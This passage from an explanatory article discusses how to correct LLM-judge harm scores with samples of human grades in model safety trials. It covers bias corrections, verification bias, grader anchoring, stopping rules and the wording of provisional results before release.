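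But the team has to estimate λ from the same few human grades, and the estimate can be poor. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when adding machine scores still gives a more precise result than using the human grades alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation between machine and human scores has to exceed 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 grades and 0.10 with 100. The invented judge's correlation with people is well above both thresholds, at 0.65 on B and 0.82 on A. A judge as weak as those in the Coin Flip study, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to 1.08, would have a correlation near 0.08 on balanced data and would fall short even with 100 grades. Mani and colleagues also found that choosing λ and calculating the margin from the same grades tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. A team can avoid this by fixing λ in the plan or by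 estimating it on one half of the grades and applying it to the other.

The team can get the same benefit more simply by dividing arm B into the 300 outputs that the judge flagged and the 700 that it passed, then drawing 30 at random from the first group and 70 from the second. It weights the harmful share in each group by the group's size. The margin is 6.1 points, the same as with the best λ, and the team has nothing to tune. A correction would not reduce the margin further, because every output within a group has the same machine score.

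Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on graders' preferences between AI responses and on 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. They divided their judges' graded scores into ten bands. Once they had sampled from each band in proportion to its size, the best correction of the type they studied reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within bands and a plain weighted average of the human grades.

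Liu and colleagues used a first batch of human grades to decide how to allocate the rest. This lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preferences. Even where the error fell, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

In the invented trial, the formula allocates 56 grades to flagged outputs from B and 44 to unflagged ones, which in theory would reduce the margin to 5.4 points. But only 20 of the 700 outputs the judge passed are harmful. If the experts grade 44 of the 700, there is a 27% chance that they see none of the harmful ones, and if they grade 70, the chance is about 12%. If that happened, the team would estimate the rate of harmful outputs at about 18% and have no sign that the judge misses any. A safety team therefore has good reason to use a larger share of its grades on unflagged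 outputs than the formula gives.

### One correction for each arm

In the invented trial, the judge overstates harm by 2 points in A and by 10 in B. If a team pools the 200 graded outputs and subtracts the average overstatement, 6 points, from both arms, it gets 16% for A and 24% for B, and the false gap of 8 points remains. Mozer proves that this always happens, because a pooled correction cancels out when one arm is subtracted from the other, so grading more outputs doesn't help. Correcting each arm separately removes the bias.

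Using human grades where they exist and machine scores everywhere else also gives biased results. With 100 outputs graded by humans per arm, this method gives 21.8% for A and 29% for B, a false gap of 7.2 points. With 400 per arm, the false gap is still 4.8 points.

The dispute over sharing one correction is livelier for a different method, which estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then solves for the true rate:

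true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour this formula because it stays correct when the graded outputs are unlike the rest, for instance when a team deliberately grades extra harmful ones. PPI becomes biased then. Their argument requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an output is truly harmful, not on which model wrote it. If so, a team can also measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new model, which would save a lot of grading.

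In the invented trial, the judge's specificity is 0.95 in arm A but 0.85 in arm B. Applying A's specificity and its sensitivity of 0.90 to B's flagged rate of 30% gives 29.4%, which makes the corrected gap between the arms 9.4 points, larger than the raw one. Using B's own specificity gives the correct 20%, but estimating both error rates from 100 grades leaves a margin of error of about 10 points, wider than the 7.8 points from using the human grades alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples.

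*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing can fail badly on real data. Fiedler used two LLM judges to compare two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead on biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
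| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate tuned PPI for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, with intervals that clearly excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave the right direction but overstated the lead. Both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, where it did barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity for each model before relying on any correction, and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between models.

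The disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes down to which assumption a team can guarantee. A team draws its own sample, so it can ensure that the graded outputs are a random sample of each arm, but it cannot ensure that a judge treats two models alike. Separate corrections from random samples are therefore the safer choice for a trial that compares models, even though they require new grades for every model.

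### When the graded outputs are not a random sample

Suppose that, to save the experts' time, the team asks them to check only the 300 flagged outputs in arm B. They confirm 180 and reject 120. They never read the 20 harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the team reports a harmful output rate of 18% instead of 20%. The judge also appears to have caught every harmful output, because the experts saw only flagged ones. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. In medicine, it arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

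A bias of two points may not matter, but the bias can also hide a difference between models. In the earlier example of subtly worded advice, 25% of B's outputs are harmful and 20% of A's, but the judge flags 180 harmful outputs from each model. Experts who check every flag will confirm all of them, and the team will report, based on human grading, that the models are equally safe. The experts will not have seen the other 70 harmful outputs from B or the other 20 from A, because the judge did not flag them.

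The team can fix this by having the experts also grade a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. If they read 100 of those 700 in B and find 3 harmful, the 95% interval for the number of harmful outputs the judge missed is about 4 to 60. Adding the 180 they confirmed gives a harmful rate of about 18.4% to 24%.

The team may still grade a larger share of flagged outputs, provided that it selects outputs at random and records each one's chance of selection. If each flagged output in B has a one-in-two chance of being read and each unflagged output a one-in-ten chance, the experts will read about 150 flagged outputs, of which 90 are harmful, and 70 unflagged ones, of which 2 are harmful. The raw share, 92 in 220 or 42%, is too high because flagged outputs are overrepresented. Counting each flagged output twice and each unflagged one ten times gives the correct total of 180 + 20 =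 200 harmful outputs in 1,000. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use weights of this kind and require that every output have some minimum chance of being read. Outputs that a researcher picked because they looked interesting can't be weighted this way, because their chance of selection is unknown.

The same problem arises if the team sends the experts mostly outputs on which a model or judge reports low confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this can under-represent confident errors. Confidence can guide the sampling, but the final estimate has to account for how many outputs were in each confidence group.

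Experts can also bias the estimate unintentionally by grading the short, clear-cut outputs first and leaving the hard ones for later. If the first 100 they finish in arm B are all easy, they may agree with the judge on every one. The correction is then zero, so the estimate stays at the judge's 30%. The formula also gives a margin of less than 3 points, as if the judge made no mistakes, even though its mistakes are all in the outputs nobody has graded yet. Shuffling the outputs prevents this only if the experts follow the shuffled order. One safeguard is to count each expert's grades only up to the first output they skipped.

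Adjudication delays have a similar effect because undisputed outputs are finished first. Suppose two readers agree on 80 of the 100 sampled outputs in B, 12 of them harmful, and the other 20 need a third reader. The rate among the finished outputs is 15%, but if 8 of the disputed ones are harmful, the sample's rate is 20%. Until the third reader is done, the team can use the worst-case range, which is 12% to 32% before accounting for sampling error.

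If human grading finishes in arm A before arm B, comparing A's human grades with B's machine scores is misleading. Here that compares 20% with 30%, and the 10-point gap is larger than the false gap the judge produces when it scores both arms, because only A has been corrected. Uneven grading is also inefficient, even when the graded outputs from B are a valid sample. If people have graded all 1,000 outputs in A and 100 in B, the margin of error for the gap is 7.6 points, compared with 4.3 if the same 1,100 grades had been split evenly between the arms.

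### Looking at the grades as they come in

If a team checks the comparison as new grades arrive each week and may stop as soon as the gap looks significant, each check is another chance for a false alarm. Checking is harmless if the result cannot change what happens next. When the arms are equally harmful, a team that tests the gap once, at the 5% level, has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If it tests after each fifth of the grading and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%.

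Early stopping also exaggerates the measured gap. At 100 human grades per arm, a gap has to reach about 11 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, any result that stops the trial at that stage will be at least twice the true gap.

A registered stopping rule can hold the risk of a false alarm to 5%, though it makes real gaps somewhat harder to detect. It does not stop early results from exaggerating the gap, because stricter thresholds mean that only larger observed gaps can end the trial. A team that stops early should therefore warn readers that its estimate is probably too large. The plan should give the number and timing of looks at the data, the threshold at each, and who will make them. That person should be neither a grader nor someone able to change the rubric. The simplest threshold divides the 5% by the number of looks, so a plan with five looks tests each at 1%. At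 the first look, with 100 grades per arm, the margin for the corrected gap is then 11.6 points instead of 8.8. The plan should also specify whether the team may stop because the gap looks small, since a team hoping to find no difference could also choose a convenient moment to stop.

Statisticians have also developed intervals that stay valid however often the team checks the results. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if it is calculated once, at a time fixed beforehand. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated as the data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. This guarantee holds whatever the stopping rule, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) explains, so the team can stop whenever it is satisfied.

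Gao and colleagues built a confidence sequence for human grading assisted by LLM judges. Their method sends people more of the outputs whose human grades are hard to predict, and it learns which outputs those are as grading proceeds. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, it needed about 870 human grades for an interval 10 points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100.

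Confidence sequences let a team check results at any time, but they need more human grades than a single planned look to reach the same interval width. For a yes/no outcome, a single planned look at randomly chosen outputs needs at most 385 human grades for an ordinary 95% interval of ±5 percentage points, without any help from a judge. A team with a fixed number of outputs and a deadline is therefore better off with one or two registered looks. Confidence sequences suit continuous monitoring, where outputs keep arriving and the time of the last look is unknown.

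If an expert finds an output that would help someone cause serious harm, the developer needs to know that day, even if grading hasn't reached any threshold for an early look. The plan can let graders report such outputs immediately without telling the team the running totals or which arm is ahead.

### If the human grades are wrong

All these methods treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues state this explicitly, and also assume that graders do not disagree or that a set procedure has resolved their disagreements. The corrected rate therefore estimates what this panel would have found if it had graded every output, including any mistakes it would have made.

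Suppose the experts again pass dangerous instructions that open with a safety warning, but the judge correctly flags them. If 5 of the 100 graded outputs in B are like this, the correction counts them among the judge's 12 false alarms and subtracts them. The team then reports a rate of 20%, when a panel that graded these outputs correctly would have put it at 25%. Having the same experts grade more outputs would narrow the interval but not correct this error.

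As with machine errors, expert mistakes made at equal rates in both arms only shrink a real difference. If the experts know which arm they are reading and judge B more harshly, the correction applies their bias to all 1,000 outputs. The calculated margin accounts only for chance in which outputs were selected for grading, so it includes neither problem.

Errors that human graders and the judge share are the hardest to notice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human annotators are an unreliable gold standard, partly because of their own biases, and that judges trained on human evaluations inherit those biases. The judge then agrees closely with the human graders, which makes Var(Y − f) and the margin of error small, but the margin does not reflect the shared bias. A related mistake is to tune the judge's prompt on the graded sample and then measure its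 errors on the same sample, which makes the judge look more accurate than it will be on the remaining outputs. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) addresses this problem when researchers train a model on their own human grades. A team that is only adjusting a prompt can use practice outputs from outside the trial.

When experts disagree about what counts as harm, the team can run the correction separately on each expert's grades and report every result. The best check for outright mistakes is the set of pre-classified outputs mixed into the trial. If the panel passes 10 of 25 outputs that outside specialists consider harmful, the corrected rate is probably far too low, whatever its margin of error.

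## What changes when machine-scored results are published first?

Suppose the team in the invented trial announces on the second day, without waiting for its experts, that the judge flagged 30% of B's outputs and 22% of A's. This is misleading because the judge's own errors produce the 8-point gap. The announcement can also damage the human grading, the only thing that would expose those errors. The damage would matter even if the judge were right, because the team would have spoiled its best way of proving it.

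### Graders who have seen the result

An expert who has read that B is worse, and who notices two writing styles among the outputs, will wonder which is B's. If the team has also published its data, she can look up the judge's verdict on the output she is grading.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far people follow an AI's suggestions. In their main experiment, crowd-workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, choosing from a list of themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its labels. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers could see GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. One version of the screen told workers that the suggestions came from an AI, and they still accepted them. By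 these figures, people adopted more than two-thirds of the GPT-4 labels they would otherwise have left out.

This also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The share of its labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A team that exposed its graders in this way would therefore see them agree more with each other and with the judge, but part of that agreement would come from the exposure.

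Suppose the experts in the invented trial can see the judge's verdicts and adopt them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. In each arm, they label as harmless 10 of the 20 harmful outputs that the judge missed. They also label as harmful 20 of the 40 harmless outputs that the judge flagged in A, and 60 of the 120 in B. The human count becomes 210 in A and 250 in B, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.03) even though the two versions are equally harmful. Agreement between the experts and the judge on B rises from 86% to 93%.

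Trained professionals can be swayed too, though perhaps less than crowd-workers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was labelled right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some of them and 2 for others. When the wrong mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the first mark, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The researchers put the difference at 22% after statistical adjustment. When the wrong mark was too lenient, who had supposedly given it made no significant difference. Every teacher saw a first mark, so the experiment could not measure how much the mark itself distorted their judgement.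 Still, a false alarm in a harm trial is the harsh kind of mistake, and the invented judge makes most of its false alarms on B.

In these experiments, graders saw a score beside each item. A headline percentage is a weaker cue, so half is probably too pessimistic for a team that publishes only totals, though its graders would still know which result to expect.

The best safeguard is to keep the machine-scored result from the graders. The team should not publish scores for individual outputs until all human grades are in. The colleague who holds the key matching outputs to arms can calculate the two totals and give them only to the people who decide about publication, so that nobody involved in the grading learns which outputs are B's. Hiding the developer's name also makes it harder for graders to connect a news story to their work. When the graders finish, the team should ask whether they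 saw the result and report the grades of those who did separately.

Asking graders to disregard a published result is a poor substitute for having them grade before it is published, though the evidence for this comes from LLM judges rather than people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM judges shift their scores towards an earlier score in their input, and that a warning to ignore it did not reduce the overall effect. On one set of industry data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections the judges would have made and overturned about 10% of their correct judgements. A second LLM judge is therefore not an independent check if its prompt includes the first one's scores.

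Bonuses for accuracy do not seem to help either. They had no consistent effect in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a pre-registered experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correction themselves, so requiring graders to justify only the grades that contradict the judge would push them towards agreeing with it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

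If graders must eventually see the machine scores, for instance to comment on the rubric, the team can have them record their own grades first. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with experience of business-school grading wrote their own rubrics and scores before the researchers showed them the automated ones, so their later opinions of the machine could not change the scores they had already recorded.

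### Authors who have seen the result

Once the team has announced that B is worse, the human grades can either confirm the announcement or embarrass the team, and they will take 800 hours either way. The team can cancel the grading, cut the sample, or let the work be delayed while the graders do other jobs. It can also change the grading criteria, for example by deciding that a disputed kind of output "obviously" counts as harmful. A team could do any of this in good faith, because if it trusts its automated judge, it will see the human grading as a formality.

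The registered rubric and cut-off prevent most redefinition, and the registered deadline, if public, puts pressure on the team to finish. The team should also sign contracts with its graders before it sees any scores, and keep the machine result from whoever settles disputes or grants extensions.

The plan should also say whose grades count. *HERA* (2026), an assessment of an AI agent that makes measurements on quantum devices, locked its scoring rules before anyone graded an item. The first expert's grades are the grades of record, and the second expert's appear beside them but are never averaged with them, so the researchers could not choose the more convenient expert afterwards. They also disclose that when the first expert graded whole sessions, he recognized the device from its measurements, so that part of the grading was not blind.

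### Grading that nobody reports

Once machine-scored results are published, few people will ask what happened to the human grades. If teams finish the human grading but report it only when it agrees with the machine judge, the public record becomes misleading. Suppose ten teams publish machine-scored gaps, five of which are false. If the human grades are accurate and teams publish only the grades that agree, readers will see five confirmations and no reversals, and will conclude that machine judges are reliable.

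The team should commit in the registered plan to reporting the human result whatever it shows, and ideally someone else should be able to enforce that commitment. An outside body could hold the plan and, on the deadline, publish either the result or a note that the grading is unfinished. The graders' contracts should let them release their grades if the developer does not. The human result should also be added to the top of the original announcement, because many readers of the first version will never see a separate correction.

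### Wording a provisional result

A bad announcement for the invented trial would read:

> Version B is significantly more harmful than version A (30% against 22%, p < 0.001). Human grading to confirm this finding is under way.

Nobody has found B harmful, since the judge only flagged its outputs. The p-value covers chance but not the judge's errors. "To confirm" announces the answer that the graders should reach, and "under way" gives no date on which a reader could complain. A better version would read:

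> These results are provisional because human grading is unfinished, and we draw no conclusion yet about which version is more harmful. Our LLM judge flagged 300 of 1,000 outputs from B and 220 of 1,000 from A. We have not checked the judge against human graders on B's outputs. If it wrongly flags harmless outputs from B 10 percentage points more often than those from A, that alone could explain the gap. Our registered primary endpoint is the share of outputs that blinded experts find harmful. We will publish it here by 1 December, whatever the result. If the experts find no significant gap, we will withdraw any suggestion that B is worse.

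The same care applies to a reassuring score. It is fair to report that the judge flagged both versions equally often, but not that B is as safe as A.

The sentence about withdrawing the suggestion comes from STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. Under its last group of criteria, on interpretation, a report should state its conclusion about the model's risk, connect it to the evidence, and say what results would have changed it. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In STREAM's sample wording, a developer sends the British and American AI institutes five conditions before testing and will raise the model's risk level if at least three are met. One condition is that more than half of an expert panel wants stronger protections.

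The standard also calls for predictions of how the model's performance may improve after release, and for the time that safety staff had to consider the results before deployment. In the sample, the team has two weeks, and deployment follows ten days later. If human grading is unfinished when the machine scores are published, the developer should report both the time between the machine scores and the release and the time between the human grades and the release. If the model was released before the human grades were ready, the developer should say so. None of STREAM's 28 criteria explicitly covers whether promised human grading was unfinished at publication, so a developer could meet the standard without disclosing this.

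A report should disclose notable disagreements and how the developer handled them. In the sample, three of eight safety staff dissent, an outside panel sides with the majority by two votes to one, and the developer then adds monitoring and shortens the interval before the next evaluation. This is harder while human grading is still under way, because a disagreement between the judge and the first human grades is an interim result, and publishing it would sway the remaining graders. The developer should describe the disagreement to an outside body and publish the details when grading ends.

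### Decisions that cannot wait

A model's release date is often set before the date of its human grading. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The head of policy at Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often have just 10 to 14 days' notice.

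Four days is still enough for some human grading. Five experts each reading six hours a day would put in 120 hours, enough to read 150 random outputs from each arm three times. With the judge's scores corrected separately for each arm, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7.3 points. If the estimated gap came out at its true value of zero, that would narrowly rule out the judge's 8-point gap. It would not show that the versions are equally safe, but it would be much better than announcing the judge's result alone.

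When even this is impossible, people often argue that an alarming machine score can justify precaution but a reassuring one cannot clear a model. The argument depends on error rates and potential losses. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and finishing the human grading would show whether this one is. Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of danger, multiplied by the loss from a dangerous release, exceeds the loss from the delay. The last two columns of the table give the break-even loss from a dangerous release, as a multiple of the loss from the delay.

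| How often the machine-scored trial raises an alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a reassuring score | Break-even after an alarm | Break-even after a reassuring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of dangerous models, 5% of safe ones | 68% | 0.6% | 1.5 | 172 |
| 80% of dangerous models, 20% of safe ones | 31% | 2.7% | 3.3 | 37 |
| 55% of dangerous models, 45% of safe ones | 12% | 8.3% | 8.4 | 12 |

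If a dangerous release would be 20 times as bad as the delay, a reassuring score is enough to justify release in the first two rows of the table. At 100 times, it is enough only in the first row. At 1,000 times, which is plausible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, it is not enough in any row. The rule that a reassuring score never justifies release is therefore sound for catastrophic risks but too strict for ordinary ones.

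The claim about alarms also has a limit. In the bottom row, an alarm raises the chance of danger only from 10% to 12%, so a developer that delays because of such an alarm should probably have delayed without it.

A developer rarely knows which row of the table applies, because a judge that belonged in the first row on older models may not belong there on a new one. Until someone has checked the judge on the new model's outputs, it is prudent to assume the bottom row. The break-even figures also hold only if human grading is perfect. If it caught only half of the dangerous models, every figure would double.

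A developer can also release a model with limited access, or make it refuse certain requests from the general public, until the grades are in. This is harder when the developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download, which McCaslin and colleagues point out is often irreversible. If the developer postpones a release because its judge's scores are alarming, it can tell a government institute why without telling the graders or the public which version looks worse.

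### The case for publishing at once

Withholding the machine scores has drawbacks. If B really is more harmful and already in use, an eight-week delay leaves its users exposed. Governments and other companies that use evaluation results to prepare also have to wait. And a team that hasn't published its scores can replace a judge whose results it dislikes without anyone knowing, whereas publishing on the second day would have put the original scores on record.

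The team can keep the scores from being changed later, without publishing them, by depositing a time-stamped copy with a third party on the first day. If B is already in use, the team should tell those who can act on the alarm, and if the possible harm is serious, also warn users in the cautious wording above. These warnings are worth some loss of blinding.

Another objection is that an automated grader that has been checked may be more consistent than a few tired experts. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites research in which people graded differently before and after lunch. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* describes a study in which 168 medical students' notes were scored on an 85-item checklist. ChatGPT, using the old GPT-3.5 model, made errors on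 1% of the items, compared with 7.2% for the people trained to play the patients. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, automatic graders ranked six chatbots' answers about heart disease much as people did. Their scores varied less than people's and showed no significant bias towards their own developers' models.

The steadiness of LLM judges is a good reason to use them on checklists but a weaker reason to use them to compare free-text outputs, because a steady judge can consistently misread B's habit of repeating requests. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found that LLM judges differ greatly in severity, as untrained human graders do, and that the agreement statistics people use to select judges do not reveal these differences. Providers can also withdraw a judge in the middle of a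 study. The audit adds that researchers can measure and monitor severity for a few hundred dollars, so a team that wants to publish early has little excuse for skipping the check.

### What happened when people checked

No public safety evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have announced a machine-scored result while its registered human grading was still in progress and then reported what the graders found. The closest example of people reversing a machine-scored result comes from coding, where maintainers in a METR study rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

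Several papers report a machine-scored result and its confirmation by people in the same publication. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment, used AI to score participants' work. Two people who did not know the hypothesis also scored 117 randomly chosen responses, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.951 with the AI's. That is very high, but a correlation over the whole sample cannot show whether the AI's errors differed between the experiment's groups.

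*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) tested whether relevance scores could help remove unneeded text from a model's prompts. Two people regraded 125 requests and settled their differences without seeing the automated grades. With the human grades, a filter based on BM25, a standard keyword formula, still changed at most 2 of 75 prompts, so the main finding held. The result for a second filter, BGE, depended on who had graded, as it changed 20 prompts with the automated grades and between 8 and 19 with the human ones.

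Automated and human scores matched less closely on the business benchmark. Their rank correlation was 0.54 on the ten assignments that all three annotators had graded. In 74% of assignments, annotators considered the automated score as good as or better than their own. They had seen the automated score before giving that opinion, so anchoring may explain some of this result.

All of these teams had both human and machine grades before they published, so their papers cannot show whether publishing the machine scores first would have harmed the human grading. The papers also probably overstate how often people agree with machines, because a team whose human graders disagreed with the machine could fix or abandon its paper before publishing.

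On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model before they had been fully checked, though this was not a trial and had no human grading plan. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. By late November, a computer had formally checked about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, and wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

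OpenAI had warned that the results were at different stages of verification. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI withdrew the three math studies quickly because any competent reader can point to a sign error in a proof. A wrong harm score on free text has no such obvious flaw, so without the promised human grades it could go uncorrected for years.
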